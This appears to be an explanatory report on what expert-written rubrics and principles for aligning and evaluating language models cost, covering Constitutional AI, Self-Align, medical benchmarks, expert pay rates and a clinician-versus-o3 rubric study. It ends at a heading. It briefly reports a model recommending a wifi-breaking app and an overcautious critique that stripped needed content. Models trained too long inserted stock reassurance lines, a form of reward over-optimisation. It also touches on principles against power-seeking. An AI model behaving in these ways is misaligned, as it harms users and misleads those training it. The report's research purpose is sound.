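# The cost of expert guidance in aligning language models, and attempts to automate it

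## What context-specific guidance is and where experts come in

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Aligning such a model means changing its behaviour so that its answers match what people want. A general instruction, such as a rule against helping with crimes, is enough for much of this work. Other tasks need guidance that fits a single case, such as what a good answer to a particular patient must contain or how to reply to a particular person in distress. Developers have usually asked specialists to write this context-specific guidance, but specialists' time is scarce and expensive. Since 2022, researchers have tried to use language models to do some or all of this work.

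### Aligning a language model

Language models need alignment because they learn to predict the next word of a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes an aligned model as one that acts on its user's intentions, both explicit (carry out the instruction) and implicit (stay truthful, do no harm).

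Most of this work uses two training methods, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples so that the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

OpenAI used both methods to build InstructGPT, the system that Ouyang and colleagues describe. It hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. They wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to copy them, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, drawn from a set of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a contractor would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. In the final test,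 the contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

So a fairly modest number of human judgments can outweigh a hundredfold difference in model size. But *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that training on rankings typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that nobody can look through them and summarise what the model is learning to do. Guidance in ordinary language avoids this problem.

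Context-specific guidance comes in a few forms. A principle is a sentence about how a model should answer, and a constitution is a written set of principles. A rubric is a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for scoring an answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the term comes from educational measurement, and each criterion in a good rubric should be explicit and a judge should be able to check it independently of the others. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model that scores or compares answers. Principles and criteria overlap. For example, "Mention the maximum daily dose" can be an instruction before the model answers and a criterion afterwards.

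### One medical question, two criteria

Suppose a person who weighs 50 kg asks how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) to take for a fever. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a general rubric criterion for such a case, "include all relevant clinical facts", with a specific one, "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg".

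A fluent answer might warn about alcohol and liver disease, recommend seeing a doctor if the fever lasts, and give a standard adult dose without considering weight. To apply the general criterion, an LLM judge has to work out which clinical facts are relevant, including weight. If it overlooks weight, the answer passes. With the specific criterion, the judge only has to look for dosing advice for 50 kg, which this answer lacks, so it fails. Whoever wrote the specific criterion has supplied the medical knowledge that the judge would otherwise need.

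Specificity is a matter of degree. Even the specific criterion leaves the judge to decide whether the stated dose is correct. A stricter version would give the milligrams per dose and the daily maximum, so the judge would only have to compare numbers. But more specific criteria are less reusable. One that fixes the dose for a 50 kg adult can't be used for a small child. A rubric written for only one query is called an instance-specific rubric, and a benchmark with a thousand queries needs a thousand of them.

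*RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways general criteria can fail: a rubric that lacks an essential criterion leaves a factual error unchecked, and a criterion that is too vague lets a wrong answer through. A better judge may compensate for a vague criterion, but a missing one is harder to make up for, because an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks (*The Coverage Selection Gap*, 2026). The problem is worst in professional work, where *Xpertbench* (2026) found that criteria such as "helpfulness" and "coherence" do not capture the technical requirements.

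There is some direct evidence that the extra detail helps. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written, query-specific rubrics helped LLM judges tell good responses from bad more than coarser rubrics or no rubric did. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Skalnes and colleagues used RubricRAG's method to produce good and bad answers to queries from HealthBench, a health benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Even under the physicians' rubrics, the supposedly good answer scored higher only about 60 percent of the time, so some of the "bad" answers were evidently not very bad.

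### Write, apply, check

An expert can do three different jobs here, and it is easy to run them together.

Writing the guidance means deciding, before anyone scores an answer, what a good answer to the query must contain. The cost of writing it grows with the number of queries. To automate this work, a model called a rubric generator reads the query and produces criteria for it.

Applying the guidance means reading an answer and marking it against each criterion, so the work grows with the number of answers. For 1,000 queries with ten criteria each, an expert panel writes 10,000 criteria once, but must make 10,000 marks for every model it tests and another 10,000 whenever a developer releases a new version. Reinforcement learning requires even more marking, because the model produces new answers throughout training and each one needs a score. No panel of doctors could keep up, which is why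 LLM judges took over this job early. Experts now often write the criteria and a model does the scoring.

Checking means reading guidance that another person or a model has written, striking out what is wrong and adding what is missing. Finding what is missing is probably harder. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose in seconds, but noticing that a rubric lacks a warning about liver disease takes much the same thought as writing the rubric from scratch. Checking can be automated too. A critic model can comment on a draft rubric and send it back for revision, and a filter can discard criteria that conflict with known human preferences. *The Coverage Selection Gap* cites OpenRubrics, an earlier method, as an example of such a filter.

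A claim that a model has "replaced expert oversight" may therefore refer to any of these jobs. For example, HealthBench uses a model for scoring, but physicians wrote the rubrics, which was the expensive part.

### How general rules saved labour

Constitutional AI was the first well-known attempt to replace a large body of human labels with a short list of principles. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a two-stage process to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness.

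In the first, a helpful model with no training in avoiding harm answered prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. One asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it accordingly. They repeated this up to four times per prompt, each time with one of 16 principles drawn at random, and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

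In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers. For each pair, another model, called the feedback model, chose the less harmful answer according to a principle drawn at random from a second set of 16. A preference model (also called a reward model) learned from these choices and then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons that people would otherwise have had to make. The researchers still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the provoking prompts. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. That comparison was somewhat biased in the method's favour, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explain an objection over answers that just refuse, whereas the older human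 labels had rewarded refusals.

The method automated applying guidance, but people still wrote all of it. Principles were drawn at random, so each had to make sense for every prompt, which is why people could write so little. A typical one begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Even these broad principles were sometimes applied where they didn't fit. In one published example, a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught. The third rewrite calls theft illegal and unethical. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final version drops it, although nothing in the question suggests that a child was asking. Reinforcement learning could also turn general principles into stock phrases. Models trained for too long added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues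 said that they had chosen the principles ad hoc for research, and that later versions should suit where the model is used and for what purpose.

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reduced human work further. Its method, Self-Align, needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. By the paper's count, InstructGPT had used 77,000 annotations. The base model, Meta's LLaMA-65b, first generated a large set of new questions from the seed prompts. For each question, it wrote a short note on which of the 16 principles in its prompt applied, then answered. Asked who is president of the United States in 2025, for example, it was to note that its knowledge ended in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge applied. The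 researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own answers, with the principles and notes removed, so that it would answer this way unprompted. A final round of training made its answers longer.

The resulting assistant, Dromedary, beat OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Letting the model select the relevant rules improved on drawing them at random, since a question about future events no longer risked a critique about children. But the rules were no more specific. Sun and colleagues had to write them before seeing any query, and fit them all into the limited text that the model could read at once. They conceded that it is hard to anticipate every situation, and that the model's knowledge may be incomplete or out of date. They had even listed questions that require legal expertise among the types that a model may answer with wrong facts. A rule that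 favours candour can lead a model to admit that it doesn't know the law, but can't give it the legal knowledge it needs to answer.

A general rule can go quite far, at least for some purposes. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained one preference model on principles aimed at five particular traits, including a stated desire for power and a tendency to seek risk. They trained another on little more than the idea of doing "what's best for humanity". The general version was only slightly worse at discouraging the traits, although more detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. "Specific" here means specific to a trait, and none of the principles was written for an individual query.

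The result makes sense if the model fills in the meaning of a vague principle from its training data, which is how *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) interprets it. Larger models were also much better at recognising many of the traits, as one would expect if the model supplied the meaning. On this view, a general rule works when the model already has the relevant knowledge and uses it. That is reasonable to assume for the wish to seize power, which people have written a great deal about, but riskier to assume for the treatment of an individual patient.

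In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them (Anthropic, *Claude’s new constitution*). That document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), generally favours judgment over strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It also leaves room for separate, more specific guidelines, for instance on medical, legal or psychological advice, where a model may need specialised knowledge that it lacks by default. It is not public who writes these guidelines. The legal scholar Yuval Shany found the passage on them very brief and their sources unclear (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

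### The part that general rules leave out

In *SPRI*, Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) concluded that the principles of Constitutional AI and Self-Align are too generic for individual queries, and proposed that a model write new ones for each query. It is not obvious that this should work. The acetaminophen criterion helps a judge because someone who understood the dosing wrote it. If a model writes the criterion, the knowledge has to come from the model, and a judge with the same knowledge might seem not to need the criterion.

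Models may be able to write useful rubrics without an expert. A model may recall a fact when asked to list what a good answer needs, yet overlook it when grading a fluent answer that omits it. A stronger model can write rubrics for a weaker judge, and a generator can retrieve domain knowledge before it writes, as *RubricRAG* does. However, *Xpertbench* warns that criteria from a model may lead a judge to reward answers that resemble its own training data rather than answers a professional would approve. A developer with no expert rubric for comparison might never notice. The evidence needs to show whether a model can write the case-specific part itself, including the facts a specialist would know to ask for.

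## Records of what expert guidance costs

The case for having a model write case-specific guidance depends partly on how much specialists charge to write it. Public information on their rates comes mostly from job adverts, companies' statements about themselves and financial documents that journalists have seen. These sources rarely separate pay for writing rubrics from pay for other work the same people do, such as grading answers.

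### Hourly rates

The newest figures are advertised rates, which AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles from the public job boards of platforms that hire people to train AI models. On 4 December 2026, there were 3,988 open roles listed with an hourly rate, and the median for the same profession varied widely between platforms.

| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
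|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Across law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI advertises a median of $300 an hour and Welo Data $12, partly because they hire in different countries. Among roles open to US residents, the gap is still 12.5-fold, from $300 at Surge AI to $24 at Volga Partners. The remaining gap presumably reflects differences in seniority and task, since a platform hiring surgeons to write rubrics and one hiring nurses to label records would both appear under medicine.

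The highest advertised rates are from October 2026, when recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. An "up to" rate is the most a hire could earn, and the adverts don't show what anyone was actually paid.

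Contracted rates are much lower than advertised ones and closer to real pay. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, says on its website that its average rate is $90 an hour (Mercor). A Financial Times profile put the average at $95, with radiologists earning up to $375, according to a summary on the news site Ben's Bites. If Mercor's figure is right, the $300 and $400 adverts are exceptional.

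A high hourly rate doesn't necessarily mean a high income. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) wrote in *When you go from $2 million a month*, a May post on Mercor's blog, that the company was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. That averages about $470 a week each, or five hours' work at $95 an hour. Most of these experts evidently fit the work around something else or can't get more of it.

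### What the suppliers earn and what they pass on

Mercor has the best-documented finances of the firms that supply experts. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that it raised the money in November 2026. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had said in July that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. Annualized revenue is normally one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is well above what customers have paid. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that annualized revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

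A financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news outlet, gives a firmer figure of $614 million for Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. These details appear in a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

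According to the same document, Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Two-thirds of $614 million is roughly $410 million, or about $2.3 million a day over six months, close to the $2 million a day that Brazeal and Shimozawa gave in May. Mercor's website now lists daily payouts of more than $4 million. At the same two-thirds share, that implies annual revenue of at least $2.2 billion.

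A developer therefore pays about $1.50 for each dollar that reaches an expert, or around $135 for an hour at the average contracted rate of $90. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56 percent in 2030, which would leave less than half of revenue for contractors.

Less information is available about its competitors. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had gross annualized revenue from AI training of nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million a year earlier, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Gross revenue includes the money passed on to contractors. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* gives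 only a valuation for Surge AI, $25 billion in 2025. A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn and is weak evidence of what its experts are paid.

Figures for what AI developers spend are rougher still. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), an article on a recruitment company's blog, cites a 2025 TIME investigation for the figure that each major developer spends about $1 billion a year on human-generated data. OpenAI expected to spend less, with a forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data in 2026 and lower amounts in later years, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The two figures may not cover the same spending, since a developer can also acquire data by licensing existing text, which involves no new expert work.

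The 30,000 people active each week in May are a much better guide to how many were working than the size of Mercor's network. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, wrote of more than five million experts in the network "getting paid to train frontier AI models", but $4 million a day shared among five million people would be 80 cents each. Even the 30,000 did not all write rubrics. According to the Advisor Perspectives column, Mercor's contractors "sometimes" write scoring guides.

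### HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for these conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. That is an average of about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician.

The physicians assigned points to each criterion, positive for desirable content and negative for undesirable content, so a rubric could penalise dangerous advice as well as reward good advice. The grader adds up the points and normalises the total. Strengths can make up for omissions because there is no minimum that an answer must reach.

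OpenAI reduced the physicians' work in two ways. Models generated most of the conversations, some from prompts designed to provoke failures and some from search queries, so the physicians did not have to invent the cases. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and OpenAI later checked its scores against physicians' scores.

### Why the work is slow

Before an expert writes anything, someone has to find and vet them. Katya, a pseudonymous worker, described the process in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Mercor had an AI interview her by video and offered her work a few weeks later. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people who were writing questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours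 and then went to other workers for review. The project was paused two days after she started and cancelled a few days later. This is one person's experience, but whenever a project ends that quickly, the time spent recruiting and onboarding people for it is largely lost.

Medical benchmarks add more steps. ClinConsensus, built by researchers at Alibaba, has 2,500 cases in Chinese, each with a reference answer and 30 criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Three separate groups totaling 141 physicians worked on it. In the largest group, 100 hospital physicians wrote about 1,800 cases and 19 senior physicians checked their work. The writers first trained on the guidelines and completed a pilot round. Colleagues in the same specialty then reviewed each case, and the senior physicians examined 10 to 30 percent of each writer's work in depth, taking larger samples where quality was lower.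 A case could go back for revision up to three times before the team excluded it.

The other two groups were smaller and had different rules. One sent every case to quality control and discarded any that still failed after three rounds. The other checked the format of every case and the medical content of about 80 percent. Senior clinicians later audited about a fifth of the remaining cases across the whole benchmark.

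Zheng and colleagues estimate that writing took about 8 physician-hours for an easy case, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one, and that independent review took another 2 to 4 hours per case. The 900 easy, 800 medium and 800 hard cases therefore took about 29,600 hours to write and between 5,000 and 10,000 hours to review. The total is about half an hour for each of the 75,000 criteria, although the hours also cover writing the case and the reference answer.

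Yet Zheng and colleagues put the cost of construction at about 1.6 million yuan, or roughly $240,000. By their estimate of the hours, that is 40 to 46 yuan an hour, or $6 to $7. The lowest median rate for medicine in the AITraining.jobs data is $37 an hour. Lower pay in China may account for part of the difference, but the hours may also be too high or the cost too low. Zheng and colleagues describe the cost as accurate only to an order of magnitude and say that exact contract terms are confidential. At $100 an hour, the same work would have cost between $3.5 million and $4 million.

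Some criteria can be reused across cases. Only about 42 percent of ClinConsensus criteria are unique to one case, and many of the rest are general points about safety and communication. The physicians could draw on a bank of 73 such points. The unique criteria tend to be harder to write, because many refer to particular drugs and doses, laboratory thresholds or guidelines.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effort of tracing criteria to sources most clearly. It presents Med Evidence Bench, another Chinese benchmark, which has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria and links every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar document. Only 14 clinicians built it. Two advisors set the scope and the rules for writing criteria, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three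 verifiers checked the evidence and two independent reviewers settled disputes.

The rules for the criteria were demanding. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, and no medical claim could be rewarded twice. The wording had to match the strength of the evidence, so a test result "suggestive of" a disease could not be described as "diagnostic of" it. Clinicians who cited a guideline also had to confirm that its recommendation applied to the patient, which could depend on age, other illnesses, specimen type, laboratory method or units.

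A language model helped check the criteria by comparing each one with a collection of about 40,000 documents and labelling it as verified, lacking evidence or unsuited to the case. Physicians reviewed every finding and resubmitted revised criteria until they were satisfied with the evidence. The model could point out problems but could not decide which criteria were included.

Disagreement between experts adds further work. In ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians marked the same answers from 11 models, making 82,500 decisions each. Zheng and colleagues measured their agreement with macro-F1, which HealthBench had also used. It takes one group's marks as the reference, calculates an F1 score for the other group's "met" marks and another for its "not met" marks, and averages the two. Both wrong marks and missed ones lower an F1 score. Perfect agreement gives 1, and coin-flipping gives about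 0.5 when the two marks are equally common. The physicians' scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model, with a mean of 0.77. Agreement was often poor when an answer was broadly plausible but left an emergency threshold, a drug restriction or a follow-up plan implicit.

Zhao and colleagues found higher agreement, with a mean macro-F1 of 0.90. Three physicians who had not worked on the rubrics marked 1,296 criteria. The researchers compared each physician with a reference drawn from the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. All the answers came from one model, so the result isn't directly comparable with ClinConsensus's. Agreement was much weaker on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. On those criteria, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.48 and 0.69 for individual physicians, compared with a mean of 0.81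 overall. So the judgments most specific to the case are also the most likely to need a second or third expert.

Another result from ClinConsensus suggests that writing a rubric is a different task from answering the question. Physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group marked their answers against the rubrics. On average, the answers met 10 of the 30 criteria. Most of the 135 physicians who wrote or marked answers were residents, who are still in training. A busy doctor may also leave out things that seem obvious, but a rubric writer has to write them all down, and a reviewer has to decide which of them an answer needs.

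### A cost formula

A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

C = F + (N × e × h × w) / a

C is the total cost and F is the fixed cost of recruitment, training, instructions and software. N is the number of items, e the number of experts per item, h the hours each expert spends on a draft, w the hourly wage and a the share of drafts accepted. Dividing by a accounts for rejected work. If every draft has the same chance a of acceptance and rejected ones are redone from scratch, an item needs 1/a drafts on average.

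In an illustrative case, a developer needs rubrics for 5,000 queries, the same number as HealthBench has conversations, and two experts each spend 0.3 hours (18 minutes) on every query at $100 an hour. If reviewers accept every draft, the experts work 3,000 hours and earn $300,000. If reviewers reject half the drafts, both figures double. With the supplier's share added at Mercor's current split, the developer's bill would be about $450,000 in the first case and $900,000 in the second, before fixed costs.

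Time per item is the most uncertain input. The example assumes 0.6 expert-hours per query, whereas ClinConsensus needed an average of 14 to 16 per case, about 25 times as many. Its physicians also wrote the cases and reference answers, and its rubrics are nearly three times as long as the median HealthBench rubric. Eighteen minutes might be enough to review a short rubric for an existing question, but not to write 30 sourced criteria for a complicated patient.

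Faster drafting may save nothing, because variable cost depends on h divided by a. If machine drafts halve the time an expert spends on each one, but reviewers accept only half of them instead of all, the cost is still $300,000. In practice, a rejected draft usually needs corrections rather than a fresh start, and in that case the formula overstates the cost of rejection.

Whether automation saves money also depends on the number of items, N. Automation usually raises the fixed cost, because somebody has to build the generator and test it against expert work, but lowers the cost of each item. If it adds G to the fixed cost and cuts the cost per item from c₁ to c₂, it saves money when N is greater than G / (c₁ − c₂). In the example, the experts cost $60 per query when reviewers accept every draft. If a generator cost $90,000 to build and test and reduced this to $15 (again, invented figures),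 it would save money only after 2,000 queries. A hospital that wants 200 rubrics for its own chatbot would therefore spend less by having its doctors write them.

### What rising revenue shows

Developers are spending much more on experts, but this doesn't show whether language models can write good guidance. Developers may have tried automated guidance and found it inadequate. Or models may have taken over much of the easier work, while developers have moved their experts to harder tasks and want more of them. Revenue from expert work would rise in both cases.

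The benchmarks provide some support for the second explanation. The ClinConsensus team tested candidate cases on DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluded those on which the models' combined score was above 50 percent. As models improve, this kind of filter excludes more cases, so each case that is kept takes more expert time. In the formula, *a* falls even if the physicians write as well as before.

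Med Evidence Bench's 319 multiple-choice questions on guidelines barely separate the ten models tested, which each got between 311 and 318 right. On its cases built from real laboratory reports, the best model earned less than half of the available points. Anyone who wants to measure progress, or train a model to improve, therefore has good reason to pay for cases like these. Similarly, in law, Mercor's website lists a benchmark of 1,749 tasks written by attorneys, on which the highest score shown is 27.4 percent.

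None of this rules out the first explanation. Developers might still need experts for the easier guidance too, and the revenue figures don't show how much guidance they buy. Foody says demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, but he was announcing a funding round for Mercor, which sells that knowledge. Mercor's plans give mixed support to his view. It bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software in which models can practise tasks. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain areas, but Mercor maintains that human experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law. It also expects developers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, although their spending could still grow if sales to other companies grow faster.

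A better test would measure, over several years, how many hours an expert who may use the latest model needs for one kind of task, such as writing a rubric for a medication question of fixed difficulty. If the hours fell while total spending rose, the growth would be coming from new or harder work. If the hours stayed the same, automation would not be helping much with that task. Suppliers' revenue can't be used to measure this because it combines writing, scoring and checking across tasks that keep changing, so Mercor's sales could double even while its experts wrote fewer rubrics from scratch.

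## A case report: clinicians and a model write rubrics for the same 823 medical cases

Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company that makes electronic health record software, has published a log of how long experts took to write rubrics and a comparison with a model's rubrics for the same cases. Neither can be learned from suppliers' revenue. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, and OpenAI's o3 model wrote one more for each case. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper also from April 2026, gives more detail on costs.

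Both papers evaluate Canvas's own product, Hyperscribe, which turns the audio of a patient's visit into chart entries, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a plan. The rubrics score these entries, which together make up a note.

### From transcript to accepted rubric

Each case consists of a transcript of part of a visit, the note as it stood when that part began, and the patient's history. The median transcript is 419 words long. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients, and a model invented the other 87. Clinicians who weren't told which cases were invented recognised them 86 percent of the time, often because the dialogue was too polished.

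Two clinicians worked independently on each case. Each read the transcript and history, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote up to 15 criteria, each starting with "Reward for", and weighted them by clinical importance. The median rubric had five criteria. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what the chart already contained. Clinicians could start from a blank page or from a fully editable starter rubric filled in from the case.

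An LLM judge then gives each criterion a mark s between 0 and 1. With weights w and k criteria, a note's score is

S = 100 × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

For example, one Hyperscribe user reported that a note was nearly perfect but recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. A hypothetical rubric for that visit gives a weight of 5 to completeness, 2 to avoiding repetition and 3 to recording the father's problems as family history. If the judge's marks are 0.8, 1 and 0, the score is (4 + 2 + 0) / 10, or 60 percent. Correcting the mistake would raise it to 90 percent. All weights are positive, so these rubrics can withhold credit for dangerous content but, unlike HealthBench's, can't subtract points for it.

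Before the researchers accepted a new rubric, the judge used it to score the clinician's best and worst notes three times each. The best note's lowest score had to be higher than the worst note's highest. A rubric that gave the best note 88, 90 and 91 and the worst note 60, 66 and 70 would pass, but it would fail if one of the worst note's scores were 89.

This test shows whether an LLM judge using the rubric reproduces the rubric author's preference between two notes. A rubric that only its author can apply is useless for automated scoring. But a rubric can pass without covering everything important, because a single criterion aimed at the worst note's most obvious fault may be enough. The clinicians wrote 5,797 drafts, about seven per case, and just over half passed. One clinician said that some of the scoring felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the system.

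The accepted rubrics scored the best note above the other by a median of 83 points. The test required the best note to score higher, but not by that much. The judge was also consistent when it rescored a note with the same clinician's rubric. The score usually didn't change, and it moved by more than 8 points only about 5 percent of the time.

### What the rubrics cost

The clinicians logged 919 hours over five months, including onboarding and training. Shah and colleagues valued their time at $100 an hour, for a total of $91,900. The cost per rubric depends on which rubrics one counts.

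| Unit | Number | Clinician cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rubric | 5,797 | $16 |
| Accepted rubric | 3,108 | $29.50 |
| Rubric used in the study | 1,646 | $56 |
| Scoring of one note with one clinician rubric | 115,220 | $0.80 |

Shah and colleagues report the second figure, which corresponds to 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. They give 3,108 accepted rubrics when discussing costs but 3,060 when describing the dataset, which changes the cost per rubric by less than 50 cents. More importantly, the study used only two rubrics per case. The benchmark's cost included the hours spent on the rest, so a better estimate is that each usable rubric cost $56 and took about 33 minutes. That is still quick compared with ClinConsensus, partly because the Canvas clinicians didn't have to write the cases or reference answers.

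o3 wrote its 823 rubrics for about $14, or roughly 2 cents each. That total matches the published token counts only if they already include the model's hidden reasoning. If they don't, the cost was closer to 6 cents. Either way, a clinician's rubric cost hundreds or thousands of times more. The clinicians' hours also paid for the choices of best and worst note, however, and somebody has to make such choices if generated rubrics are to face the same test.

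The last row of the table shows why paying for expert rubrics can still make sense. Seven versions of Hyperscribe each wrote ten notes for each of the 823 cases, and every note was scored with two clinician rubrics, for a total of 115,220 scorings. The rubrics cost 80 cents per scoring. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 29 seconds of a clinician's time, too little to read a note and mark it. Testing an eighth version would lower the cost per scoring to 70 cents. Shah and colleagues estimate that computing cost about $15,000 more for writing the notes and $10,000 for scoring them, including the scoring with o3's rubrics.

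### Agreement across seven versions

To compare the rubrics, the researchers ranked each version's ten notes on a case three times, once with each clinician's rubric and once with o3's. They used Kendall's tau to measure how similar two rankings were. Ten notes make 45 pairs, and two rankings either agree or disagree on which note in each pair is better. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by 45. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when there are as many agreements as disagreements, and −1 for reversed rankings. A tau of 0.55 means the rankings agree on about 35 pairs and disagree on about 10.

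| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Median tau, clinician and clinician | Median tau, clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by note section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
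| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics clearly agreed more with each other than with o3's. For the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other.

The clinicians' rubrics agreed less because the notes had improved. When the scores of ten notes range from 50 to 90 percent, two rubrics with different criteria usually still rank the bad notes below the good ones. By version 5, at least a quarter of scores were 100 percent and most of the others were close to it. The order then depends on small details that clinicians disagree about and on random variation in the judge's marks. Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression. The same rubrics scored all seven versions, so the clinicians hadn't become less consistent.

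Ties make these figures harder to interpret. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of machine translation, predicts that ties will become more common as systems improve and shows that variants of Kendall's tau treat them differently. Shah and colleagues don't name the variant they used.

Other research has found the same effect. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked reports written by AI research tools and agreed less when the tools were close in quality. Including weak systems can also make agreement look better than it is. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), removing the 15 lowest-ranked of 75 search systems reduced the tau between human and machine assessments from 0.89 to 0.84.

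Ceiling compression should also have lowered the agreement between clinicians and o3, but it didn't. Shah and colleagues infer that the generated rubrics improved, which can't be literally true because o3 wrote them once and only the notes changed. The rise in agreement is also small. Agreement with o3 was already 0.44 for version 3 and was 0.42 for version 7.

It may have held steady for at least two other reasons. The clinicians wrote their criteria to separate two particular notes, and if later versions stopped making the mistakes in the worse note, those criteria would no longer distinguish between notes. o3 saw only the case and none of the notes to be ranked, so its criteria may have stayed useful for longer. Alternatively, o3 may have written rubrics that contain what most clinicians care about and leave out each one's particular concerns. Such a rubric could agree with both clinicians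 more than they agree with each other. It would be good for ranking notes but would lack the unusual point that only a specialist would think of.

### Missing checks on the generated rubrics

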